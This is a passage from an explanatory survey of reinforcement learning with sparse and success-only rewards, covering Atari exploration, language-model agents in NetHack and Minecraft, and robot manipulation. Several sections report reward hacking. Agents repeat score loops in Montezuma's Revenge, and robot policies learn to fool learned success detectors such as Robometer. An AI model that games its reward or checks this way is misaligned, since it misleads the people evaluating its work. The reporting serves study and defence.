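4. In each group, the winner is the survivor with the highest score. If several are level, the winner is the one whose screen has the largest RND error, meaning the least familiar one. Dead particles load the winner's snapshot, while the other survivors carry on from where they are. If the whole group has died, each particle goes back one to three snapshots along its own history.
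5. After 10 to 20 such rounds, the whole group loads the winner's snapshot. Any group whose best score is below the best overall then moves to the overall winner's position.

The 20-step corridor shows why using where each attempt ended helps so much, even without a richer reward. If 128 particles guess at the first step, about 32 will guess right, and the program moves the other 96 up to join them. The chance that all 128 guess wrong at any given step is about 10⁻¹⁶. The population therefore gets through in 20 rounds, or 2,560 guesses, compared with a trillion attempts for an agent that must guess all 20 actions in a row.

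Mhammedi and Cohan prove a similar result for a tree in which every step of the correct path has a wrong branch. A single random walker reaches the end of a path of depth D with probability 2^−D. A population of walkers needs only about D log(D/δ) moves to succeed with probability 1 − δ, because walkers on the wrong branches die off quickly and copies of the others replace them. The result depends on the wrong branches being deadly. Mhammedi and Cohan note that for any fixed search strategy, someone could construct a tree that still takes exponential time.

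In Montezuma's Revenge, a particle can easily survive by staying on a safe platform, so survival alone is a poor guide. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND measure and chose winners at random from the survivors, the search never completed the first level. Earlier agents received the same measure as a bonus. Here it only breaks ties, so it can't outweigh the score, and no policy has to keep relearning how to pursue a reward that changes as places become familiar.

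The search produces a chain of snapshots rather than a policy. Mhammedi and Cohan use sticky actions throughout, so repeating a fixed sequence of moves would soon fail, and the program discards the actions in any case. A second phase trains a neural network by OpenAI's backward method, using the best chains from ten separate searches in place of the human recording. It cuts each chain into as many as ten segments, each ending at a reward, and trains on all of them at once. The starting point moves back when at least 20 per cent of recent attempts match the chain's score, and forward again when fewer do. Once the starting point reaches the beginning of the game, the required rate rises to 95 per cent. Training clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counts no more than a small one, but the final evaluation uses the full score.

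| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,517 | about 16,211 | about 2,328 |
| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty, routes found by search | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty, trained policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are more recent agents that train on novelty bonuses. Mhammedi and Cohan took the figures for other methods from the original publications, so the amounts of training differ, and Go-Explore searched in a version of the game without sticky actions. Even so, the differences in score are large. Across ten training runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the worst policy averaged 130,501 and the best 263,111. The Pitfall average is about nine tenths of the game's maximum of 112,000. Go-Explore's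 666,474 on Montezuma's Revenge is still much higher, but that version of Go-Explore was given details of the game.

Unlike in the corridor, finding successful routes took fewer frames than training a policy to follow them reliably. Each search used 400 million frames, or about 77 days of play, and took about eleven hours on 128 processors. Ten searches therefore used 4 billion frames, while training a policy on their results took 15 to 20 billion.

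Both phases require loading saved states on demand, and Mhammedi and Cohan tested the method only in emulators and simulators, including simulated robot hands. The finished policy doesn't need resets. The search also had help beyond the score. It detected when the player lost a life, and in Pitfall it treated any loss of points as a death, which removed the misleading penalties that keep other agents at the start. Mhammedi and Cohan also kept resetting Pitfall's twenty-minute timer during the search by writing to the console's memory, but they left it running when they trained and tested the policies.

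### Points that an agent can collect for ever

Better search also brought out flaws in the score, including one that was already well known. After reaching a treasure room, an agent can repeat a particular sequence of actions indefinitely, collecting 1,000 points each time, without going on to the next level. To exclude such games, Mhammedi and Cohan's evaluation program discards any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000.

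Their search found another that nobody had documented. In the middle room of each level, a player on the right-hand rope can jump left and touch the platform where a skull rolls back and forth. If the player is carrying a key, the game takes it and awards points, as if the key had opened something. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can repeat this without limit.

This loop traps any method that puts the score first. Each time a particle goes round it, its score rises further above those of particles exploring new rooms. It becomes the winner, the dead particles in its group load its snapshot, and groups with lower scores then move there too. Soon most of the search is repeating the same loop in the same level. To stop this, Mhammedi and Cohan added a check that runs whenever a particle earns points. The check compares a small patch of the screen with stored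 pictures of the middle room, and looks in the last four frames for the sudden movement of a jump from the rope. If both match, the program marks the particle as dead, so it can't become a winner.

A sparse reward can still misstate the task. Unlike the cup reward, the score in Montezuma's Revenge gives points for events that usually accompany progress, and an agent can repeat a few of these events in a loop. Such loops are excellent play if the task is to get as many points as possible, but if the task is to get through the temple, the score can rank an agent stuck in the middle room above one that completes several levels. The score already had this flaw when early agents scored zero, but it didn't affect them because they never got far enough to find the loops. The two fixes close two known loops, so the score may still rank some policies incorrectly.

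However, some odd ways of scoring aren't flaws. Some of the highest-scoring policies go back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. This looks similar to the middle-room loop, but the agent uses these keys to open the way forward. Doing so sometimes completes levels faster, and certain levels can't be finished without taking the first room's key several times. Mhammedi and Cohan treat this as part of the game and leave it in their scores. Nobody can tell the two behaviours apart from the score alone, without knowing what the keys are for.

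### Agents that already know about the game

None of these agents knew what a key or a ladder was when they started. In autumn 2026, agents built on language models finished two much longer games, NetHack and Minecraft, after being told the goal in words. Neither run trained the model on the game's reward.

NetHack is a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt and the next one takes place in a new dungeon. To win, the player has to descend to the bottom for an amulet, carry it back to the top, and then take it through a further series of worlds to an altar (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*). Early language models got almost nowhere. In the first results on BALROG's benchmark page, *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which averaged 1.57 per cent progress. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt,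 after 37,140 game turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, had expected a win to require a carefully handmade interface, but reports that the model wrote its own software for reading the screen and sending commands. The model played open-book, with access to the game's source code.

The Minecraft run was closer still to a success-only task. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single paragraph of instructions with one criterion, defeating the Ender Dragon. Reaching the dragon takes thirteen dependent steps, from gathering wood with bare hands to finding the portal to its world. The agents controlled their players by writing short programs, 2,783 in all, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes at a cost of about $520.

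The agents died 605 times on the way, which would have been hopeless in the corridor. But a dead player in Minecraft comes back to life in the same world, where the team's portals, shelters and chests remain, so a failure at step ten doesn't send the team back to step one. The agents also kept shared notes, so one player's fatal mistake could become a rule for all four.

Most importantly, they could learn from things other than reward. The dragon killed them 69 times, and for hours their attacks had no lasting effect. About 21 hours in, one agent pointed out that crystals on the surrounding pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and figured out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes after destroying the last one. The success criterion alone would have shown no progress until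 the dragon died.

Prior knowledge replaced much of the exploration that an untrained agent would have to do. Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon had extensive knowledge of Minecraft from its training data, and that the run doesn't test whether it could play an unfamiliar game. The difficulty was set to Easy, and the software gave the agents an exact list of nearby blocks and creatures, even those behind solid rock. Knowledge of a game is still not enough to win it, since Kenny observes that a model can explain NetHack's dangers perfectly well and then fail to act on the explanation.

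It is also unclear how reliably such agents succeed. Faldor and colleagues report one run, their first. They mention two other projects whose agents had recently killed the dragon, but one agent had 37 ready-made tools and the other played in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. Ryan and colleagues, who work for the software-testing company Antithesis, argue that the NetHack wins so far needed lucky dungeons and characters suited to beginners. They say their own search program finds a winning route in nearly 80 per cent of dungeons within five minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which had won at NetHack, failed to finish Minecraft in the 141-hour test described in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

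## Robot hands and arms told only whether they succeeded

Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, which awards points along the way, many robot-arm tasks have no natural score before the end. For example, a box is either on its target or not. A success-only reward is therefore easy to write for manipulation, the part of robotics that deals with grasping and moving objects. A good dense reward takes more work. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites a brick-stacking project that needed a reward formula with five carefully weighted terms.

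Random movements rarely earn the success-only reward. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024), Koprulu, Li and colleagues note that finding any reward becomes exponentially harder as a task takes more steps, as in the corridor. In one of their simulated tasks, an arm with two fingers has to lift a box 5 cm wide to a target between 10 and 45 cm above the table. The fingers have to grip the box and hold it until the arm brings it within 7 cm of the target, but random commands soon open them.

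### Flipping bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues first isolated the problem in a toy task. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent has to turn a random starting string into a random target string. It gets −1 at every step until the two match. (This is a minimum-time version of the success-only reward, since an early success costs fewer points, but all failed attempts still score the same.)

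There are 2^n possible strings, and an attempt of n steps can reach at most n new ones. With 13 bits, an agent with no idea what to do has at best a 13 in 8,192 chance of hitting the target, or about one in 630. With 40 bits, it has at best one chance in 27 billion.

An ordinary deep Q-network solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits but failed on longer ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that novelty bonuses wouldn't help, because the agent already sees plenty of different strings and there are far too many to search. Rewarding it for the number of correct bits would solve this toy task, though a similar reward may be hard to find for a more complicated one.

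Their method kept the original reward and solved the task with up to 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ strings. The agent could have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training. But its network took both the current string and the target as input, so it could learn to flip a bit that didn't match, whatever the target was.

### Turning a failed push into a success

The method, Hindsight Experience Replay or HER, treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at something else. Suppose a robot has to push a box to a point 20 cm to the left. For 30 steps the arm misses the box. Then it hits it and pushes it 15 cm straight ahead, where it stays until the attempt ends at step 50. The box never comes within 7 cm of the target, so all 50 rewards are −1. HER then does the following:

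1. It stores the 50 steps in a memory called the replay buffer, with the original target and the rewards of −1.
2. It looks up where the box ended and makes that point the new target.
3. It recalculates the rewards. While the box is more than 7 cm from the new target, the reward is still −1. Once the box comes within 7 cm, at step 35 say, the reward is 0 for the rest of the attempt.
4. It stores a second copy of the 50 steps with the new target and the new rewards.

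The learning algorithm then trains on both copies. This is valid because the target affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the box responds to them. The algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. From the second copy, the robot learns what to do when the target is straight ahead. After many accidental pushes in different directions, it can work out how to push the box to the left.

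HER also produces a curriculum without anyone designing one. At first the new targets are places an untrained arm can reach by accident, and they become harder as the arm improves. However, the arm learns very little from an attempt in which it never touches the box, because the new target is then the box's starting position and every action appears to succeed.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a simulated arm with seven joints and three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. They trained the arm with DDPG, an algorithm related to Q-learning that handles continuous movements. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. With a novelty bonus, it made some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly.

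The choice of new targets mattered most for sliding. Using only the final position as the new target worked for pushing and lifting, but HER solved sliding almost perfectly only when it used several positions that the puck reached later in the same attempt. Four or eight new targets per step worked best. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the stored steps still had their original target.

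Hindsight experience replay helped even when every attempt had the same target, but the arm learned faster when the targets varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recommend training on many targets even if only one matters.

Lifting needed extra help because an arm that never picks up the box only produces new targets on the table, which don't teach it to lift. The researchers recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half the training attempts from there, much as OpenAI later started its Montezuma's Revenge agent near the key. The researchers then found that they didn't need these starts if some of the original targets were on the table. When they moved the trained policy to a real robot, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in its position readings, it succeeded in all five.

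### Distance rewards that failed

The obvious alternative is to reward the robot for getting the box closer to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards of the form

r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p,

where g is the target position, and s and s′ are the box's positions before and after the action. With λ = 0, the robot pays a penalty for the remaining distance at every step. With λ = 1, it earns the reduction in distance. They tried both, with p = 1 and p = 2, and neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any of the tasks. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the box didn't help either.

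They suggest two reasons. The distance reward measures something different from the final test, which checks only whether the box is close enough to its target, and it penalizes clumsy attempts. With λ = 0, p = 2 and distance in metres, the robot gets −0.04 per step if it leaves the box 20 cm from the target and −0.09 if it knocks the box to 30 cm away. A robot that can't yet push accurately does better by leaving the box alone, and some of the trained robots did learn not to touch it. Under the success-only reward, the robot gets −1 per step in both cases, so a bad push doesn't lower its reward.

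This result doesn't rule out dense rewards in general, since the experiment covered only simple reward formulas and one main learning algorithm. Koprulu and colleagues built a dense reward from demonstrations and earlier experience. It estimates how many steps the robot needs to reach the nearest point on a demonstration and follow that demonstration to the goal, then rewards the robot for reducing that number. Because this is potential-based shaping, it leaves the best policies unchanged, and it sped up learning considerably even when the demonstrations were poor. But it requires much more information than a reward based on straight-line distance.

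HER requires that the outcome of a failed attempt count as a possible goal. Formally, there must be a function that takes any state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. If the goal is to move a box to some position, the function returns the box's current position. A robot told to "close the microwave" has no such function, because its sensor readings don't include an instruction describing what it did instead.

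### A simulated hand with 24 joints

Go-With-Uncertainty, the search program that did well at Montezuma's Revenge, finds successful attempts without needing other goals. Mhammedi and Cohan also tested it on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated human-like hand. The hand has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, open a door by its handle, or grasp a ball and carry it to a target. They removed Adroit's usual dense reward and kept only the reward for completing the task.

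| Task | Median frames to first success | Mean frames to first success | Success rate of trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 24,142 | 26,797 | 100.0% |
| Door | 224,338 | 272,688 | 98.1% |
| Relocate the ball | 69,546 | 275,372 | 95.2% |

The frame counts come from 100 searches per task. For the ball, the mean is far above the median because some searches took much longer. The slowest needed about 8 million frames, still far fewer than the 400 million of each Montezuma search. The trained policies worked from camera images alone, and the positions of the nail, the door, and the ball and its target varied between attempts. Mhammedi and Cohan know of no earlier method that solved these tasks from images with sparse rewards and no expert demonstrations.

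However, the search rewarded contact as well as success. It gave a particle +1 when the hand first touched the handle, hammer or ball, and treated the particle as dead if the hand then lost contact. The search copied its highest-scoring survivors, so particles soon gathered in states where the hand was touching the right object. From there, random movement only had to complete the task. The second phase, which trained the policies, used only the reward for completing the task.

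A walking robot in a maze received no reward for intermediate progress, and only flipping over counted as a failure. The search still found the goal, but took 10.2 million frames on average.

### Robots that start with some skill

Many robots now start with a pretrained policy instead of random movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Developers first train it to imitate recordings of human-controlled robots. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses imitation to reach a reasonable success rate before starting reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning with sparse rewards is difficult on long tasks. It also warns that unstable updates can ruin a working policy, after which every attempt fails and the rewards no longer provide a learning signal.

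*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes a particularly plain version of the second stage. The policy makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting situation. Each gets 1 for success or 0 for failure, and an algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The algorithm makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any that didn't help. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the program has nothing to compare, so it discards the group and samples more. The program also makes the policy's choices more random during training so that its attempts differ.

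On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the average success rate from 91.0 to 99.1 per cent. A model that had seen only one demonstration of each task improved more, from 48.9 to 96.9 per cent overall and from 17.3 to 91.7 per cent on the longest tasks. A policy trained entirely in simulation also improved on real two-armed robots, from 17.5 to 38.5 per cent over four tasks.

The reward allowed the policy to use a different method from the one it was shown. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can there instead. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so pushing is a good solution if only the can's final position matters. A designer who wanted the can lifted during the move would have needed a different success test.

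The same reward achieved nothing when the starting policy never succeeded. The *SimpleVLA-RL* experiments varied the number of demonstrations before reinforcement learning on five harder two-armed tasks:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success before | Average success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The model given no demonstrations had already trained on a large collection of robot data, but it couldn't do any of these tasks. Every attempt earned a reward of 0, so further training had no effect.

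A very low starting success rate was almost as bad. On a task that involved picking up two bottles, the policy trained on 100 demonstrations improved only from 1.2 to 4.3 per cent, while the one trained on 1,000 improved from 29.7 to 68.3 per cent. If the success rate is the same in every starting situation, the weaker policy initially produces both successes and failures in about 9 per cent of groups of eight attempts, compared with 94 per cent for the stronger one. It therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for each useful group. Other factors also matter, because two other tasks both started near 10 per cent, but one reached 51.6 per cent and the other only 18.8.

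Once a policy sometimes succeeds, researchers can also derive a more detailed reward from the final results. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses temporal-difference learning to train a model that estimates, at each moment, the probability that the attempt will succeed. The model learns only from the final 0 or 1. A good grip then earns credit as soon as it raises the estimate. But if every attempt in the training data fails, the correct estimate is always 0, so no action earns credit.

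### Two ways to get past zero

A language model can supply the new goals that HER lacks for a task such as closing a microwave. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a model that processes images and text a video of a failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction that the robot did carry out, or outputs that nothing meaningful happened. It then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. The robot trains on these scores as well as on the original task.

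The starting policy had a success rate of zero on "close the microwave", and ordinary GRPO did not raise it. With relabelling, the rate reached 60 per cent after 60 training steps. Relabelling paired the policy's failed attempts with instructions such as "Pull the microwave door open" and "Put the mug inside the microwave". These trained it on the microwave, the door and the idea of opening, the opposite of closing. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that the policy reused these concepts when it learned the original instruction.

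The policy chose its actions in response to the original instruction, so training it on a different one requires a correction. The exact correction is the product, over every step so far, of the ratio of the action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one. Small differences compound over a whole attempt, and the median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², which would have wiped out most of the signal. Kakade and Langford raised much the same objection to importance sampling in long chains. Xu and colleagues used only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94, accepting some bias in exchange.

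On a set of altered LIBERO tasks, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. It also outperformed GRPO trained with a learned dense reward for progress on the original instruction. On a real arm, it raised the success rate from 0 to 56 per cent in 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22 per cent. GRPO's improvement means the starting policy must have succeeded occasionally in training, even though it scored 0 when tested. A policy with a measured success rate of zero can therefore still succeed often enough for GRPO to start learning.

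People can also correct the robot during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a timing belt. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a general-purpose image network instead of a pretrained robot policy. An operator can take over the arm with a hand controller to correct mistakes, and intervenes less often as the robot improves. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty on some tasks for opening and closing the gripper needlessly.

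HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation learning, mostly with the same amount of human help, averaged 49.7 per cent. On three of the tasks, the researchers also tried removing the human help:

| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
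| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Demonstrations were enough for flipping the object, but the dashboard task also needed corrections from operators. If operators keep taking over for long stretches and finishing the job, the learner overestimates how good the states before the takeover are, and training can become unstable. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tries to make better use of the corrections, still begins each task with 20 successful demonstrations.

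### When the success detector is wrong

Even in a simulator, which can check the exact position of every object, someone has to decide what counts as success. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) counts an attempt as successful if it reaches the goal state at least once, so a robot could put a cup on a shelf, knock it off and still pass.

Real robots usually have to judge success from camera images. For each HIL-SERL task, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. The classifier was usually more than 95 per cent accurate, and they added examples where it made mistakes. But accuracy on single images can overstate how reliable the classifier is over a whole attempt. From their figures, a ten-second attempt would produce about 120 images. If the classifier wrongly reported success on 1 per cent of failure images, and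 its errors were independent, it would reward 70 per cent of failed attempts. Consecutive images look alike, so errors cluster and the real figure would be lower. A policy can also learn to produce images that the classifier mistakes for success.

To avoid training a new classifier for every task, researchers have tried using general models that score a video against a written instruction. These models make the kind of error described earlier for the cup and the shelf. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down. When a robot successfully opened a drawer, the same model gave it 2 out of 5.

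Training can make such errors much more common. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) finds that this is the main way general-purpose models fail as rewards. They miss brief events, misjudge partly hidden objects, and give credit when a task only looks nearly finished. When the specialised model in that paper failed, it was more often because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

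A policy can also get better at the task and at fooling the detector at the same time. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL team) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was the probability of success given by Robometer, a general reward model for robots. At the start, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1 per cent. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the simulator's own measure of task completion was the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

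The usual checks would have missed this, because success was rising and Robometer scored a successful attempt above a failed one 85 per cent of the time. Most failures were easy to recognise because the arm had achieved very little. When the arm had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the successful attempt higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In a related test, its rule for declaring success accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 per cent of real successes.

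Training makes an outcome more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. If the reward doubles the weight of attempts that open either the right or the wrong drawer, relative to everything else, their shares rise from 17.2 and 14.1 per cent to roughly 26 and 21 per cent, while the share of attempts that achieve nothing falls from 68.7 to roughly 52 per cent. Opening the wrong drawer therefore becomes more common even if Robometer scores the right drawer slightly higher.

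The problem carried over to a real arm, where training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. To reduce these failures, the team redrew each simulated video with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then used Robometer to score the new version. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. With this reward, success in simulation rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8 per cent. The method needs no human labels, but training has to take place in a simulator that can redraw the scene.

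## Reaching tasks where the sparse reward gave the better policy

If a sparse reward never gets training started, there is no way to judge the policy it would have produced. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares sparse and dense rewards on a task easy enough for both to work. The dense reward trained the agent fastest, but a sparse reward of −1 at every step produced the best policy.

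### Three rewards for one arm

The task, Reacher, uses a simulated two-joint arm that moves in a plane. The agent observes the fingertip's position and velocity and the direction and distance to the target, and sets the torque at each joint. The designer wants the fingertip to reach the target quickly and stay there. The hard version has a smaller target than the easy one.

| Reward | Outside the target | Inside the target | When the episode ends |
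|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | minus the distance to the target | 1 per step | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 0 | 1 per step | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 per step | −1 per step until the fingertip has almost stopped | when the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

The guiding reward is dense, and the contact reward is sparse. The minimum-time reward has the same value at every step, whatever the arm does, but the number of steps varies. An arm that finishes after T steps has a return of −T, so without discounting

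expected return = −(average number of steps to the goal).

The sparse reward ranks policies by their average time to reach the target, so it matches the goal of arriving as soon as possible.

Vasan and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the minimum-time return −100 × (1 − 0.99^T) for an arrival after T steps. Arriving after 50 steps gives a return of about −39, after 100 steps −63, after 500 steps −99.3, and never arriving gives −100. Earlier arrival still gives a higher return, but a very slow arrival is worth almost the same as none. A single reward of 1 on arrival would have a discounted return of 0.99^(T−1). The minimum-time return is 99 times that, minus 100, so with the same discount the two rewards rank all policies identically.

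A penalty for each step can train a learner differently from a reward for the goal. If value estimates start at zero, the penalty lowers the estimates of actions the learner has tried and so pushes it towards untried ones, as in Koenig and Simmons's analysis. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) also found that simple Q-learning agents learned faster from the step penalty than from the goal reward. The effect is less reliable in a neural network, where lowering one estimate also changes others.

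A penalty for each step can backfire if the agent can end the episode by failing, as in the corridor. Vasan and colleagues avoided this by ending an episode only when the arm reaches the target. If the arm runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the step penalties keep adding up, along with an extra penalty for the reset. With a penalty of 1 per step, a limit of 100 steps per attempt and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

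### Slower to learn, faster to arrive

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward, all with the same soft actor-critic (SAC) settings. SAC learns from stored experience and encourages some randomness in the policy. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, followed by those with the contact reward. Learning with the minimum-time reward was slowest and varied most.

The finished policies trained with the minimum-time reward, however, reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer.

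More surprisingly, the policies trained on the sparse reward also did well when scored on the guiding reward. They matched the policies trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one, so the guiding-reward agents hadn't found the best policy even for their own reward. In Singh and colleagues' terms, if F is the guiding reward, that same reward was not the best R for this learner. The guiding-reward policies did badly on the minimum-time task, where they often failed to slow down enough in the target to finish an episode.

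The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, however, because the episodes also end differently. In a guiding or contact episode, an agent that can reach the target in 50 steps also has to learn to stop there, and it spends the other 950 steps holding still. In the minimum-time version it gets a new target straight away, so it could practise reaching 20 times in the same 1,000 steps. These differences may account for some of the advantage, but the experiment can't show how much.

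### How a distance reward can bias the policy

The guiding reward's distance penalty shrinks as the arm approaches the target, so an arm that stops just short loses very little per step. Under the minimum-time reward, the same arm loses a full point per step no matter how close it is. The guiding reward also includes a bonus for being inside the target, which should discourage stopping short, but the agent has to discover that bonus.

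Three of the researchers behind the Reacher study later encountered this kind of problem when they helped train a simulated arm to pick up objects such as an apple or a toy duck (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*). The arm received a distance reward for approaching the object and further rewards for touching and lifting it. Only two of eleven runs exceeded 90 per cent success. In the failed runs, the arm hovered near the object without learning to grasp it, because the distance reward didn't reward it for lining up its fingers. When the arm was instead rewarded for how much of the camera's view between its fingers the object filled, nine of eleven runs passed 90 per cent. That reward is dense too, so density alone didn't cause the hovering. The arm also received different information about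 the object's location in the two sets of runs, which may have contributed to the difference in success.

Distance to the goal can also be a poor measure of progress when the route leads away from the goal. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained simulated racing drones to fly through a series of gates. The dense reward scheme rewarded each reduction in distance to the next gate. The sparser one rewarded passing gates and completing laps, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turning commands. On the tracks with obstacles, a drone had to fly away from the next gate before reaching it.

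| Track | Dense: success | Dense: lap time | Sparse: success | Sparse: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

Success means completing three laps. On the complex track with obstacles, the drone trained on the dense reward didn't hit anything but never completed a lap.

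Under the dense reward, a drone that flies one metre away from the gate and then one metre back loses one point and regains it. Without discounting, the detour doesn't lower the total reward, and it leads to the rewards beyond the obstacle. But the loss comes first, and a learner that hasn't yet got round the obstacle has received only the loss. The reward can therefore steer exploration away from the best policy even when that policy would score highest.

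For a similar reason, *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) used a reward of −1 per step, with Hindsight Experience Replay, for a vehicle that steers at both ends. Such a vehicle may have to move away from its goal to line up with it, as a driver does when parking.

### Counting hits before training

The minimum-time reward works only if the agent reaches the goal often enough to learn. Vasan and colleagues found they could predict success by running the untrained policy, which moves at random, for 20,000 steps and counting how often it hit the goal. They varied the hit rate on the two Reacher tasks and on Ball-in-Cup, where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup. A higher initial hit rate was associated with better final performance.

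They settled on ten hits per 20,000 steps as enough. Their learner stores the latest 100,000 steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of 256. At that rate,

hits in a full buffer = 100,000 × 10/20,000 = 50,

so one stored step in 2,000 reaches the goal. The chance that a batch contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^256 ≈ 0.12,

or about one batch in eight. With one hit per 20,000 steps, it would be about one batch in 78.

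SAC needs steps that reach the goal to learn which states are better. For any other step, it moves the value estimate towards −1 plus 0.99 times the estimated value of what follows (leaving aside its bonus for randomness). If no step in the buffer reaches the goal, every estimate drifts towards −100, and the estimates don't show which states are better. A step that reaches the goal has nothing after it, so its target is −1. States just before the goal then get higher estimates than the rest, and the difference spreads to earlier states. As the policy improves, it reaches the goal more often and adds more of these steps to the buffer.

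Ten is a rule of thumb for this learner. With batches of 128 and the same hit rate, only one batch in 16 would contain a goal step. But the general idea fits an argument in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), which defines reward density as the share of transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward and argues that low density alone is a poor guide to difficulty. By that definition, the minimum-time reward has a density of zero on every task, including those an agent learns easily.

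### Changing the time limit without changing the task

The hit rate depends heavily on how long the agent has before a reset. A short limit may cut off attempts that would have succeeded, while a long one lets the arm stay in an unpromising position when it could be starting again.

Vasan and colleagues tried three time limits for each attempt on a real Franka arm. In 20,000 steps, the untrained policy averaged 12.6 hits with a 3-second limit, 13.0 with 6 seconds and 7.8 with 30 seconds. The 3-second limit gives about 270 attempts, of which around 5 per cent succeed. The 30-second limit gives only about 30, of which perhaps a quarter succeed. The longest limit therefore has the highest success rate per attempt but produces the fewest hits in the same number of steps.

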